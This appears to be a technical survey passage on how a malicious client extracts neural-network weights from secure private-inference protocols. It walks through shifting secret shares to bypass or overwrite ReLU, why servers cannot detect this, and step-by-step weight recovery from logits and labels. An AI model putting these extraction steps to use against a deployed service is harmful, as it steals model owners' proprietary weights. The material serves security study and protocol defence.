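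In Delphi, the server garbles the circuits. In Garimella and colleagues' faster variant, the client garbles them instead, and a semi-honest protocol doesn't check what a circuit computes. A malicious client could garble a circuit that leaves the hidden value unchanged or applies a different function to it, and then mask the result as usual. The server would evaluate the circuit and receive a random-looking number. The variant saves the client storage but would also give a dishonest client more control than it has in Delphi.

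### Quadratic layers

In a quadratic layer, the client sends plain numbers during the query and no garbled circuit protects them. When the parties square a hidden value $y$ with a Beaver triple $(a, b, c)$, they open $d = y - a$ and $e = y - b$ by sending each other their shares. The client can add $\delta_1$ to its share of $d$ and $\delta_2$ to its share of $e$. The parties then compute

$$(a + d + \delta_1)(b + e + \delta_2) = (y + \delta_1)(y + \delta_2).$$

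If the client shifts $d$ and $e$ by the same amount $\delta$, the result is $(y + \delta)^2$. If it shifts only $d$, the result is $y^2 + \delta y$, so the error depends on the hidden value $y$. In the earlier example, with $y = -3$, $a = 20$ and $b = 7$, honest parties open $d = -23$ and $e = -10$ and get 9. If the client adds 5 to its share of $d$, they open −18 and −10, and the four terms sum to $140 - 200 - 126 + 180 = -6$, which is $(y + 5)y = 2 \times (-3)$.

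This is still an additive attack in the sense of Genkin and colleagues, because the client has added a number to one of the multiplication's two input wires. The server can't detect the change to the client's share of $d$, because an honest share would look equally random.

The client can also add $\varepsilon$ to the masked result it sends after the multiplication. This shifts the activation's output by $\varepsilon$, as a wrong mask does in a ReLU layer.

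Quadratic layers give the client less control than ReLU layers in one respect. A client can push a hidden value onto the side of ReLU that is flat or the side that has slope 1. A quadratic has no flat or straight part, so no choice of $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ removes the square or makes the result independent of $y$. But a client that sees the logits can still compare runs. If the quadratic layer comes just before the last linear layer $W$, the logits from a run with $\delta_1 = 1$ and an honest run on the same input differ by exactly $Wy$, because the squares cancel.

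### The same shifts in Gazelle

A Gazelle client handles its shares at different points, but it ends up with the same two shifts around each activation.

| Step | Delphi | Gazelle |
|---|---|---|
| The client enters its share of $y_i$ | During preprocessing, open to changes | During the query, open to changes |
| Someone supplies the mask for the activation's output | The client, open to changes | The server |
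| The client passes on the result | It returns labels, which garbling protects | It encrypts a number it can read, open to changes |

The last row differs because a Gazelle client decodes the circuit's output itself. The server never requests the output labels, so authenticity doesn't protect the output. The client can add $\varepsilon$ to its share before encrypting it. The server then adds its own share under the encryption, and the linear layer acts on $z + \varepsilon$. The client doesn't need to know the output mask to do this, so the server's control of the mask doesn't prevent it.

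Gazelle's garbled circuits therefore let the client shift every later message it sends. A Delphi client must choose its shifts for a ReLU network before the query starts. Within a single query, this is a minor restriction, because even a Gazelle client sees only uniformly random shares until the query ends and so learns nothing that would help it choose better shifts. Either client can use the result of one query to choose the shifts for the next, but a Delphi client that prepares a batch of queries in advance must choose the shifts for all of them before seeing any of their results.

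### Why the server can't notice

For each hidden value in a Delphi ReLU layer, the server receives one plain number,

$$\text{ReLU}(y + \delta) - \rho \pmod p.$$

The client draws its masks uniformly from the $p$ possible values. Subtracting a uniform number from any fixed number gives a uniform number, so the value the server receives is uniform whatever $y$ and $\delta$ are. To shift the output as well, the client can draw $r$ uniformly, encrypt it and enter $\rho = r - \varepsilon$, which is also uniform. In the small network, the server receives each number from 0 to 1008 with probability 1/1009, with or without the shifts. The client draws fresh masks for each query, so the same holds over any number of queries.

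To catch the client, the server would have to compare these plain numbers with the masks and shares the client committed to earlier, but the server has seen those only as ciphertexts and as choices in an oblivious transfer. A test that could distinguish 72 from 73 would break either the encryption or the transfer. Chen and Fan make the corresponding argument for protocols in which the client re-encrypts its share, based on semantic security, the property that encryptions of different messages look alike to anyone without the key.

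The unencrypted numbers have exactly the same distribution in honest and deviating runs. The ciphertexts and oblivious transfers are only computationally indistinguishable, so a server with unlimited computing power could in principle detect the shifts, but it could also read the client's input. The same masks hide an honest client's input and a deviating client's shifts, and the server can't weaken them for one client without weakening them for all.

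A private inference server can't check inputs for suspicious values, such as random noise, as an ordinary prediction service can. It can count an account's queries and see when they arrive, but neither depends on the values inside the messages.

### The model as the client now sees it

A semi-honest client can choose only the input $x_1$. A deviating client can also choose a shift before and a shift after each activation. If $\delta_i$ is the shift before the $i$-th activation, $\varepsilon_i$ the shift after it and $b_i$ the bias of layer $i$, a network with $L$ linear layers computes

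$$y_i = M_i x_i + b_i \quad (i = 1, \dots, L),$$
$$x_{i+1} = \text{ReLU}(y_i + \delta_i) + \varepsilon_i \quad (i = 1, \dots, L-1),$$

and the logits are $y_L$. The client has turned a function of $x_1$ into a function

$$F_W(x_1;\ \delta_1, \varepsilon_1, \dots, \delta_{L-1}, \varepsilon_{L-1}),$$

which equals the honest prediction when all the shifts are zero. Chen and Fan write the service in essentially this form for a client that receives only a class label. That client enters its share of the logits into one last secure computation, so it can shift each logit too. A client that receives the logits would gain nothing from that, because it does the last addition itself.

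In the small network, an honest client chooses two numbers per query, while a deviating client chooses eight, or ten if the protocol returns only a label. In a large network, a deviating client gets two extra inputs for every ReLU, so it can have far more shifts to set than input pixels.

Where these inputs enter the network matters more than how many there are. A change to $x_1$ passes through every layer before it affects the output, so the client has to separate the effects of all the matrices, whereas a change to $\varepsilon_{L-1}$ passes through only one matrix. The client still can't read any hidden value directly, but it can intervene right next to whichever layer it wants to study.

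### Bypassing and overwriting ReLU

Lehmkuhl and colleagues use the shifts to remove the activation function. They point out that without non-linear layers a network would just be a linear system, which is easy to solve. The client adds a number $\delta$ large enough to make $y + \delta$ positive. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone, and the client then takes $\delta$ away again:

$$\text{ReLU}(y + \delta) - \delta = y.$$

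In the notation above, it sets $\varepsilon_i = -\delta_i$. The client doesn't need to know $y$, only a rough bound on its size.

Chen and Fan also push hidden values the other way. If the client subtracts a large $D$, the input to ReLU is negative and the output is 0. The client can then add any value $v$ it likes:

$$\text{ReLU}(y - D) + v = v.$$

The next linear layer receives exactly $v$, and nothing that happened earlier in the network has any effect on it. On the input $(1, 0)$, the small network gives:

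| | Honest run | Bypassed | Overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of first linear layer | (2, −3, 1) | (2, −3, 1) | (2, −3, 1) |
| Shift before ReLU | none | (100, 100, 100) | (−100, −100, −100) |
| Output of ReLU | (2, 0, 1) | (102, 97, 101) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Shift after ReLU | none | (−100, −100, −100) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Input of second linear layer | (2, 0, 1) | (2, −3, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Logits | (1, 8) | (−5, 11) | (2, −1) |

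The client bypasses ReLU in Delphi by adding 100 to each share it enters, which turns $(441, 157, 806)$ into $(541, 257, 906)$. It also adds 100 to each mask it enters but encrypts the original masks. The server receives $(371, 933, 99)$ instead of the $(371, 936, 99)$ it would receive if the client were honest. Only the second number differs, because ReLU would have left the other two hidden values unchanged.

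The bypassed run produces the logits $W_2 W_1 x_1$, which depend on the weights of both layers. The overwritten run produces $(2, -1)$, the second column of $W_2$, which does not depend on $W_1$. Overwriting therefore lets the client work on one layer at a time. The client can also mix the two, for example by overwriting an early layer and bypassing the later ones, or by treating each entry of a layer differently.

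Pooling layers do little to hinder the attack. A max-pooling layer passes on the largest number in each small window of an image. Chen and Fan treat it and the ReLU that follows as one non-linear step whose inputs the client can shift. The client can make the layer select a particular entry by adding a large negative number to every other entry in the window. Where a network adds the outputs of two earlier layers, as ResNets do, the client must control both outputs to set the next layer's input.

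Chen and Fan expect their method to carry over to other activation functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU6, which caps its output at 6, and leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative numbers. For smoother functions like swish, they suggest pushing the input into a region where the curve is almost straight. ReLU6 and leaky ReLU are less convenient than ReLU, though. The sloped part of ReLU6 is only 6 units wide, so a bypass requires a much better estimate of the hidden value. Leaky ReLU has no flat part, so some of $y$ always gets through and the client can't overwrite it exactly.

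### How large a shift can be

The client can't reliably bypass ReLU by choosing an enormous $\delta$, because the arithmetic is modulo $p$ and a shift that is too large wraps around. In the small network, if the client shifts a hidden value of 2 up by 503, it gets 505, which counts as −504. ReLU then turns this into 0, so the client loses the value it was trying to preserve.

Suppose the client knows only that the hidden value lies between $-B$ and $B$. To bypass ReLU, it needs $y + \delta$ to stay between 0 and $(p-1)/2$ at both ends of that range, so

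$$\delta \geq B \quad\text{and}\quad \delta + B \leq \frac{p-1}{2}.$$

Such a $\delta$ exists exactly when $B \leq (p-1)/4$. Overwriting gives the same condition with the signs reversed. For $p = 1009$, a shift of 252 works for all hidden values between −252 and 252. For a 20-bit prime like Gazelle's, the limit on $B$ is roughly 262,000 in fixed-point units. If the client knows the values are off-centre, it can adjust the shift, and their whole range then only has to fit into about half of the field.

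Juvekar and colleagues chose a 20-bit modulus to fit the fixed-point inputs and the sums within a layer. Leaving as little spare room as possible, so that the largest hidden values wrap around under any useful shift, probably wouldn't help the server much, because the client also controls how large the hidden values are. The client can set the input to zero, so that the first linear layer outputs only its biases. It can then overwrite the first activation with zeros to do the same for the second layer, and so on. At the layer it wants to study, it can set one input to a small number and the rest to zero. Each hidden value is then a bias plus one weight times that number, while the modulus has to fit sums over a whole layer.

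### Malformed ciphertexts

Every shift so far uses properly encrypted numbers. A malicious client can also send a malformed ciphertext or public key, which is a separate problem.

Every ciphertext in Gazelle's lattice-based encryption starts with random noise, and decryption works as long as the noise stays below $q/(2p)$, where $p$ is the plaintext modulus and $q$ is the larger ciphertext modulus. With the 60-bit $q$ and 20-bit $p$ that Juvekar and colleagues use, that limit is about $2^{39}$.

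When the server multiplies a ciphertext by its weights, it multiplies the noise by them too. The client has the secret key, so it can decrypt the server's reply and subtract the message to get the remaining noise. It also knows the noise it started with. In a simplified picture where each encrypted number has its own noise, a client whose noise was $(3, -1)$ would find $W_1 \cdot (3, -1) = (7, -13, -2)$ in the reply. This gives it three equations for the weights, even though the server has masked the message perfectly.

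Function privacy, also called circuit privacy, means that the server's reply reveals nothing about the function the server computed beyond what the decrypted message shows, even to someone with the secret key. According to *XONN* (2019), a paper on private inference with binary networks, the standard form of the BFV encryption scheme lacks this property. Gazelle's designers proposed two ways to add it, but *XONN* notes that their implementation includes neither.

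A common remedy is noise flooding, in which the server adds enough random noise to its reply to hide the part that leaks information, but not so much that decryption fails. For 40 bits of statistical security, the level that Xu and colleagues use, the added noise should be about $2^{40}$ times as large as the noise it hides. This factor alone exceeds Gazelle's limit of $2^{39}$, so a server would need larger ciphertexts. Juvekar and colleagues object to flooding for this reason and propose an interactive decryption step with a garbled circuit instead.

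Flooding also requires the server to know how large the original noise can be. If the client is honest, the server can calculate a bound from the encryption scheme. A malicious client can make a ciphertext with far more noise than the scheme prescribes, and the server can't measure that noise without the secret key. After the server multiplies the ciphertext by its weights, the noise may be too large for the flooding to hide. A malformed public key can cause a similar problem when the server uses it to randomise its reply.

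*Maliciously Circuit-Private FHE* (Ostrovsky, Paskin-Cherniavsky and Paskin-Cherniavsky) notes that earlier work on fully homomorphic encryption had considered only semi-honest circuit privacy. The paper requires that the reply reveal only the function's value on some well-formed input $x^*$, even when the key and ciphertext are malformed. This $x^*$ corresponds to the input $x'$ in the malicious definition of security.

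A protocol can instead make the client prove that its ciphertexts are well formed. In Xu and colleagues' protocol, the client attaches a zero-knowledge proof that its ciphertexts are valid encryptions of numbers it knows, without revealing those numbers. The parties also generate the client's keys once, in a joint protocol that is secure against a malicious client. A forum post, *Proving BFV input-ciphertext validity in Noir/UltraHonk (ZKPoK for fhEVM-style inputs)*, lists what such a proof must show for BFV. The client must have built both parts of the ciphertext from the public key by the correct formula, with noise below a fixed bound, a random factor whose coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1, and a message in the allowed range. According to the post, an unaudited prototype takes about 0.9 seconds to produce one proof at a small parameter size.

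These proofs don't stop the shifts. An encryption of 73 is valid whether the client later enters 73 or 72, so a proof about the ciphertext alone can't show that the encrypted value matches the one entered later. A protocol that resists malicious clients must address both problems.

So far, malformed ciphertexts seem to be only a gap in the security argument, since no published attack appears to have used them to recover a network's weights from a hybrid protocol. The attacks by Lehmkuhl and colleagues and by Chen and Fan both shift hidden values without using ciphertext noise.

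### Other protocols with the same opening

Lehmkuhl and colleagues trace the attack to two features they find in six semi-honest protocols: SecureML, MiniONN, EzPC, Gazelle, Delphi and CrypTFlow2. These protocols evaluate the network one layer at a time, with a round of interaction for each layer, and after every round the client and server hold additive secret shares of that layer's output.

These protocols compute a layer in different ways. MiniONN uses homomorphic encryption to prepare multiplication triples, as Juvekar and colleagues describe, while Gazelle applies the weights directly to the encrypted share. The difference hardly matters to a malicious client, because in both cases the client holds an additive share that it must feed into the next step.

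Chen and Fan describe hybrid protocols in general as working the way Gazelle does, and they include CrypTFlow2 and Cheetah among them. The shifts only require an activation step that accepts whatever share the client enters and returns a share the client can alter, so the step needn't use garbled circuits.

Both lists classify protocols by their structure. This is good evidence that the shifts work, because the algebra depends only on how the parties share a value. It is weaker evidence about other vulnerabilities in a particular system, since each way of computing an activation has its own messages, which a malicious client may also be able to alter.

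A related group of protocols gives the client even more control. To save time, the server computes the linear layers under encryption and lets the client decrypt the results, apply the activation function and encrypt the outcome. *Shuffling is Not Enough* (2026) examines one such system, SAFHIRE, in which the server hides the order of the values with a secret permutation. The client can still apply ReLU to the shuffled values because ReLU treats each one separately. But the client can also skip ReLU or encrypt any numbers it likes, so it doesn't need a large shift to bypass or overwrite anything.

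A client that sees the model's hidden values (activations) in shuffled form may not have to deviate. *Shuffling is Not Enough* found that this leakage allows a client to fingerprint a model, trace which model it descends from and improve extraction attacks based on logits. Some protocols for transformers, the networks behind language models, also reveal shuffled activations to the client. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) presents an attack on this design and tests it on two small language models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2. The attack needs pairs of activations that are very close together, but a language model's input consists of discrete tokens, which a client can't change by a tiny amount. The attack instead gets the small differences from random errors that the protocol makes when it rounds activations.

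## Recovering weights when the client sees the logits

A client can extract a linear model while following the protocol. In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026), a hospital gets encrypted risk scores from a lab's linear model, which has four weights and a bias, and recovers all five numbers with five queries. A query of all zeros returns the bias, and a query with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere returns the bias plus one weight. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the hospital uses only the scores it is supposed to get.

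Activation functions make deeper networks harder to extract, but a deviating client can bypass these functions. Lehmkuhl and colleagues published an attack based on this in 2021, along with Muse, their protocol for preventing it. They report that the attack needs 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that relies on honest predictions.

### What the attack requires

The attack relies on layer-by-layer evaluation and additive shares after each layer, two features that Lehmkuhl and colleagues identify in Delphi and similar protocols. The server must also send its share of the logits to the client at the end, so that the client can use the logits in equations. If Delphi instead returns only a class label, the client cannot set up these equations and needs another method.

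The client must also know the size of each layer and a rough bound on the hidden values. It learns the sizes from the protocol, and it needs the bound to keep its shifts from wrapping around the modulus. The server must keep the same weights throughout, since the client combines answers from many queries.

Lehmkuhl and colleagues present bypassing ReLU as the central idea in their slides. Chen and Fan add that the client solves the resulting linear system from enough inputs and outputs, using $1/n_c$ queries per parameter, where $n_c$ is the number of classes. The algebra below is a reconstruction that fits both accounts. In it, the client also overwrites hidden values, as in Chen and Fan's own attack. Lehmkuhl and colleagues' attack scripts, which are included in the Muse code, may separate the layers differently.

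### From the last layer to the first

Bypassing every ReLU isn't enough by itself. In the small network it leaves the client with the product

$$W_2 W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -5 & 2 \\ 11 & 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

which it can read off with the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. These four numbers can't determine twelve weights, and many other pairs of matrices have the same product.

The client therefore starts with the last linear layer, $M_L$, where only one unknown matrix lies between its shifts and the logits. It overwrites the layer's input with zeros and gets the bias $b_L$. Then it overwrites the input with a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, and gets $b_L$ plus column $j$ of $M_L$. A layer with $d$ inputs takes $d + 1$ queries, or $d$ if it has no bias.

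Next comes the layer before it, and so on back to the first. Suppose the client has already recovered every layer after layer $i$. It overwrites the input of layer $i$ with a vector $v$ of its choice, so that nothing earlier in the network matters. (For the first layer it simply sends $v$ as the input.) It then bypasses all the later ReLUs. The rest of the network is now a matrix that the client can compute,

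$$A_i = M_L M_{L-1} \cdots M_{i+1},$$

plus a constant $c_i$ that comes from the later biases. If the client bypasses the ReLUs of layer $i$ as well, the logits are

$$A_i (M_i v + b_i) + c_i.$$

The client knows everything here except $M_i v + b_i$. This vector equals the bias $b_i$ when $v = 0$, and $b_i$ plus the corresponding column of $M_i$ when $v$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

But $A_i$ has only $n_c$ rows, so the client gets $n_c$ equations, and layer $i$ usually has more outputs than that. In the small network, the input $(1,0)$ with all three ReLUs bypassed gives the logits $(-5, 11)$. The true hidden values $(2, -3, 1)$ fit this result, but so do $(5, -8, -6)$ and infinitely many others. Repeating the query returns the same two equations, and doubling the input only doubles both sides.

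To get a solvable system, the client lets through only some of the layer's neurons (a neuron being one position in a hidden layer). It bypasses ReLU for $n_c$ of them and pushes the rest far below zero, so that their outputs are 0. If $S$ is the set of neurons it lets through, $y_S$ their hidden values and $A_{i,S}$ the matching columns of $A_i$, then

$$\text{logits} - c_i = A_{i,S}\, y_S.$$

This system has $n_c$ equations and $n_c$ unknowns. The client solves it, then repeats the query with the next $n_c$ neurons until it has covered the layer.

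### The small network in seven queries

The small network has two classes, so the client can recover two hidden values at a time. It has no biases, so the client can skip the queries with zeros.

| Query | Input | What the client does at ReLU | Input of second layer | Logits | Weights recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | Overwrites with (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 3) | First column of $W_2$ |
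| 2 | any | Overwrites with (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (2, −1) | Second column of $W_2$ |
| 3 | any | Overwrites with (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (−1, 2) | Third column of $W_2$ |
| 4 | (1, 0) | Passes neurons 1 and 2, zeroes 3 | (2, −3, 0) | (−4, 9) | 2 and −3 |
| 5 | (1, 0) | Passes neuron 3, zeroes 1 and 2 | (0, 0, 1) | (−1, 2) | 1 |
| 6 | (0, 1) | Passes neurons 1 and 2, zeroes 3 | (−1, 4, 0) | (7, −7) | −1 and 4 |
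| 7 | (0, 1) | Passes neuron 3, zeroes 1 and 2 | (0, 0, 5) | (−5, 10) | 5 |

From query 4 on, the client doesn't see the input of the second layer and has to work it out from the logits. In query 4, it writes $a$ and $b$ for the first two hidden values and uses the columns of $W_2$ it already has:

$$a + 2b = -4, \qquad 3a - b = 9.$$

The solution is $a = 2$ and $b = -3$. Since the input was $(1, 0)$, these are the top two entries in the first column of $W_1$. Query 5 returns the third column of $W_2$ multiplied by the third hidden value, so that value must be 1. Queries 6 and 7 recover the second column of $W_1$ in the same way.

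To make query 4 in Delphi, the client changes only five numbers. Suppose the parties draw the same masks as in the honest run, so that the client's shares are $(441, 157, 806)$ and its next mask is $(640, 73, 911)$. For the first two neurons, the client adds 100 to both the share and the mask it enters into the circuit. For the third, it subtracts 100 from the share and leaves the mask unchanged. It therefore enters the shares $(541, 257, 706)$ and the mask $(740, 173, 911)$, although it had encrypted the original mask.

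The server's shares are $(570, 849, 204)$, so the three sums in the circuit are 102, 97 and −99. ReLU turns the last one into 0, the circuit subtracts the mask, and the server receives $(371, 933, 98)$. With an honest client, it would have received $(371, 936, 99)$. The server multiplies by $W_2$, adds its own mask and sends back $(351, 894)$. The client adds its stored share $(654, 124)$ and gets $(1005, 1018)$, which is $(-4, 9)$ modulo 1009.

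The seven queries return fourteen numbers for twelve weights. Two of the numbers are redundant because queries 5 and 7 each yield two equations for a single unknown. The client can save a query by combining inputs. It keeps query 4, then sends $(0, 1)$ and passes neurons 2 and 3. The logits $(3, 6)$ give the weights 4 and 5. It then sends $(1, 1)$ and passes neurons 1 and 3. The logits $(-5, 15)$ give hidden values of 1 and 6, each the sum of two weights. Subtracting the weight already known in each sum (2 in the first, 5 in the second) leaves −1 and 1. With the three queries for $W_2$, the total is six, which equals the twelve weights divided by the two classes.

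### How many weights a query can yield

The same count holds for larger networks. A layer with $d$ inputs and $m$ outputs has $(d+1)m$ weights and biases, and recovering it takes

$$(d + 1) \left\lceil \frac{m}{n_c} \right\rceil$$

queries, where the brackets mean rounding up. Ignoring the rounding, that is one query for every $n_c$ parameters, as in Chen and Fan's summary. A model that returns a single score reveals one parameter per query. ResNet-20, a small image network with about 270,000 parameters, would take around 27,000 queries if it had ten classes.

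A Delphi client is limited mainly by having to learn about every layer from the same few logits. It does see them in the correct order. In SAFHIRE, the client decrypts each layer's whole output at once, but in shuffled order. *Shuffling is Not Enough* reports exact recovery of all the linear layers of a ResNet-20 from 5,712 queries, though the shuffling hides the order of the entries within each column.

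More classes don't always help, because a narrow layer later in the network can limit the equations per query more than the number of classes does. ResNet-18 for ImageNet has 1,000 classes, but its last linear layer has only 512 inputs. Anything the client learns about earlier layers must pass through those 512 values, so a query gives at most 512 independent equations about those layers. This raises the number of queries needed for the network's 11.7 million parameters from about 11,700 to about 22,000.

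In principle, a client could also do better than $1/n_c$. Each logit is a number modulo $p$, and a small weight uses only part of that range. If the client overwrites the small network's hidden values with $(1, 100, 0)$, the logits are $(201, -97)$. If it also knows that every weight in $W_2$ is between −4 and 4, it can split 201 into $2 \times 100 + 1$ and −97 into $-1 \times 100 + 3$, and recover two columns of $W_2$ from one query.

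*Shuffling is Not Enough* proves that a client needs at least $d$ queries to recover a layer with $d$ inputs, even if it sees the layer's entire output. With fewer queries, some direction is orthogonal to all of them, and the weights can change along it without affecting any answer. The proof allows weights of any size, so it doesn't rule out using fewer queries by packing several small weights into one number. However, packing requires a modulus large enough to hold the packed weights, and it fails if the protocol rounds off the low digits.

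### Biases, convolutions and pooling

If the small network had biases, the client would need one more query for the last layer, in which it overwrites all hidden values with zeros, and two more for the first layer, with the input $(0, 0)$. It would then subtract the biases from its other results. Ten queries would recover all seventeen weights and biases.

Real networks often follow a linear layer with a normalisation layer, which rescales the linear layer's outputs. Chen and Fan merge consecutive linear steps like these into one layer. The client recovers the merged weights and can't tell how the server split them between the original layers, but it doesn't need to know that to run the model.

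A convolution can be written as a large matrix with few distinct entries. For example, a layer with 3×3 filters, 16 input channels and 32 output channels, applied to a 32×32 image, becomes a matrix with about 537 million entries but only 4,608 different weights. To recover them, the client sets one pixel in one input channel to 1 and everything else to 0. If the pixel is away from the edge, it affects nine positions in each of the 32 output channels, and each of these 288 hidden values is a bias plus a different weight. With ten classes, the client can recover these values in 29 queries. Repeating this for all 16 input channels takes 464 queries, close to a tenth of the number of weights. The biases take only four more queries, because every position in a channel has the same bias.

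If the filter moves two pixels at a time, each pixel is multiplied by only some of the filter's weights. The client then has to place the 1 in several positions, but each position involves fewer unknowns, so the total stays about the same. Gazelle hides the filter size, but a client could find it by checking how far the effect of one pixel spreads.

Average pooling is linear and becomes part of the matrix $A_i$, but it restricts which neurons the client can let through together. Many image networks average each channel over the whole image just before the last linear layer. Two positions in the same channel then affect the logits in the same way, so a client that lets both through can recover only the sum of their hidden values. The client therefore has to choose neurons from different channels.

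Max-pooling also becomes linear once the client has fixed which entry in each window is the largest. The client can examine only one hidden value per window in each query, but in the example above it can easily find ten windows in different channels.

In a ResNet, a skip connection carries a block's input around some of the block's layers and adds it to their output. When the client overwrites that input with $v$, both the skip connection and the layer under study contribute to the logits. If the connection passes $v$ on unchanged, the client can compute the connection's contribution and subtract it. Some skip connections have their own weights, which the client can recover first by zeroing the activations inside the block. The client can't separate the biases of the two branches, because the network uses only their sum.

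For the quadratic activations that Delphi can use in place of some ReLUs, the client has to compare two queries instead. For the input $(1, 0)$, the small network's squared hidden values are $(4, 9, 1)$ and its logits are $(21, 5)$. If the client adds 1 to one factor of each of the first two squares, the products become $(6, 6, 1)$ and the logits become $(17, 14)$. The logits change by $(-4, 9)$, the same result as in query 4. If several quadratic layers lie between the target and the logits, the client has to take differences of differences, and with this method each extra layer roughly doubles the number of queries.

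### Exact weights and deep networks

Lehmkuhl and colleagues report that their attack extracts weights perfectly, while the best earlier attack only approximated them. These must be the fixed-point weights used in the protocol, because the server rounds its original weights before the first query and no query can recover the digits lost in rounding. A client that has the rounded weights can still reproduce the service's predictions.

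This is more than a client could get from an ordinary prediction service. Chen and Fan point out that exact extraction is impossible there, because different sets of weights can give the same predictions. For example, the server could double the first row of $W_1$ and halve the first column of $W_2$. Doubling a number doubles its ReLU, so every honest prediction would stay the same. But a deviating client can tell the two networks apart because it sets the hidden values itself. If it overwrote them with $(1, 0, 0)$, it would get $(0.5, 1.5)$ from the rescaled network instead of the $(1, 3)$ it gets from the original.

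Accounts differ on how well the attack handles deep networks. Lehmkuhl and colleagues say that the cost of their Muse attack grows with the number of parameters and not with the number of layers. They compare it with a 2020 attack by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, which uses only honest queries, and say they tested theirs on networks 100 times deeper and with 60 times as many parameters. Chen and Fan put the greatest depth at 10 for the Muse attack and 4 for the 2020 attack, a ratio of only 2.5. Either the two groups count depth differently or one of the figures is wrong. Chen and Fan also present their own method as free of the numerical error that very deep networks cause, but they don't measure that error for the Muse attack.

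The number of queries depends mainly on the number of weights, so a deeper network with the same number of weights takes about as many queries. Whether the recovered weights are exact depends on how the protocol rounds and how the client solves its equations.

If the protocol never rounds hidden values during a query, the network's depth doesn't reduce precision. The client can solve its equations exactly modulo $p$ whenever the matrix is invertible. A random square matrix is not invertible with probability about $1/p$, roughly one in a million for a 20-bit prime. If that happens, the client lets through a different set of neurons.

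But a protocol can hardly avoid rounding in a deep network. Multiplying two numbers with eight fractional bits gives a number with sixteen, and another layer makes it twenty-four, which no longer fits into a 20-bit modulus. The usual solution is to round the hidden values back to eight fractional bits between layers. Each rounding adds a small error that the client doesn't know, and the later layers carry it on to the logits. If $e$ is the total error there, the client's solution is

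$$A_{i,S}^{-1}(\text{logits} - c_i) = y_S + A_{i,S}^{-1}\, e.$$

The weights lie on a known grid of fixed-point values, so the client can round its solution to the nearest grid point. *Shuffling is Not Enough* proves that, for a client that sees a layer's output directly, rounding recovers the exact value if the error is less than half a grid step, and no method can guarantee exact recovery if errors can be larger than that. For a client that sees only the logits, this limit applies to the error after multiplying by the inverse matrix.

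In query 4, suppose rounding changes the logits from $(-4, 9)$ to $(-3, 9)$. The client gets about 2.14 and −2.57, which it rounds to the correct weights, 2 and −3. If the second logit is also off by 1, so that the client sees $(-3, 8)$, it gets about 1.86 and −2.43 and wrongly rounds the second weight to −2.

A nearly singular matrix, one whose columns point in almost the same direction, makes this much worse. Suppose that the known part of a network were

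$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 101 \\ 99 & 100 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The hidden values $(2, -3)$ would give the logits $(-103, -102)$. If rounding changed the first logit to −102, the client would calculate hidden values of $(102, -102)$. Without rounding in the protocol, this matrix would cause no problem, since its determinant is 1 and its inverse has whole-number entries.

Deep networks tend to produce such matrices because $A_i$ is a product of all the later weight matrices. Each of them stretches some directions more than others, and these differences multiply over many layers. (Skip connections probably help the client because they let part of the signal through unchanged.) Chen and Fan's concern is therefore reasonable for a protocol that rounds between layers, or for a client that solves its equations in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

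The client also works backwards, so a mistake in one layer enters the matrix $A_i$ for every earlier layer and makes those results less reliable. No error carries over if the client rounds every weight to the correct grid point. It can check for mistakes after each layer by sending one more query with random values and comparing the logits with its own prediction. Chen and Fan's attack recovers each layer independently, so its errors don't build up across layers.

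A client can reduce the error in the weights it recovers in several ways. It can try different sets of neurons, in the target layer or in later ones, and compute in advance which set gives the best matrix. It can use a number larger than 1 in $v$ to increase the weights' effect relative to the rounding error, up to the limit set by the modulus. It can also let through fewer than $n_c$ neurons at a time and use the spare equations to reduce the error. This last option requires extra queries, so exact recovery of a deep network may take more than one query per $n_c$ weights.

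Fang, Zheng and Gu (2026), in *CRISP*, use least squares to find the weights in a related case, where a client learns a linear layer's inputs and outputs through a flaw in a later protocol. This works if the inputs are varied enough to give an invertible matrix. Otherwise they use ridge regression, which adds a small term to make the matrix invertible but yields only approximate weights. On one layer of a seven-layer network, their mean squared error stayed below 0.0001, which allows a typical error of up to 0.01 per weight. With eight fractional bits, a grid step is about 0.004, so this bound doesn't guarantee that rounding would recover the exact weights. A client in the Muse attack avoids this problem because it sets the layer's inputs and can make one entry non-zero at a time. Its difficulty comes from the layers after the one it is studying.

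Xu et al. and Fang et al. both write that the Muse attack recovers a model's parameters completely, but they cite the original result rather than repeating the experiment. Lehmkuhl et al. keep their attack scripts in Python, separate from the protocol's Rust code, which suggests that they simulated the shifts without running the cryptography. A simulation is good evidence that the algebra works, but the weights might be less exact against a real service if the simulation didn't round hidden values between layers as that service does.

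## Recovering weights when the client sees only the class label

If the protocol returns only the predicted class, the client can't set up the equations used in the logits attack. In query 4 on the small network, the client saw the logits $(-4, 9)$ and solved $a + 2b = -4$ and $3a - b = 9$ for two hidden values. From the label "second class" it would learn only that $a + 2b < 3a - b$, or $3b < 2a$. Half of the $(a, b)$ plane satisfies this inequality, including the true values $(2, -3)$.

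Chen and Fan published an attack for this case in 2022 called SEEK, short for safe-error extraction. The client shifts hidden values as before, but it first brings two classes to a tie and then checks which further shifts break it.

### Finding a tie

A critical point is a setting of inputs and shifts at which two classes tie for the highest score. The two logits are equal there, which gives the client an equation again. A tiny change in either logit also decides which class wins, so the client can use the label to detect whether a shift inside the network has reached the logits.

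The client finds a critical point by bisection. It draws random shifts for one layer until two of them give different labels. The logits change continuously between the two shifts, so two logits must tie where the label changes. The client tries the midpoint, keeps the half that still has different labels at its ends, and repeats until the ends are close enough.

In the small network, the input $(1, 0)$ gives the logits $(1, 8)$ and the label "second class". In this version of the protocol, the client can also shift the logits. Adding 16 to the first logit changes the label to "first class". Adding 8 also gives the first class, while adding 4 or 6 gives the second. Adding 7 gives the first class, assuming the protocol returns the first class when the two logits are equal. The tie is therefore at 7, where the logits are $(8, 8)$.

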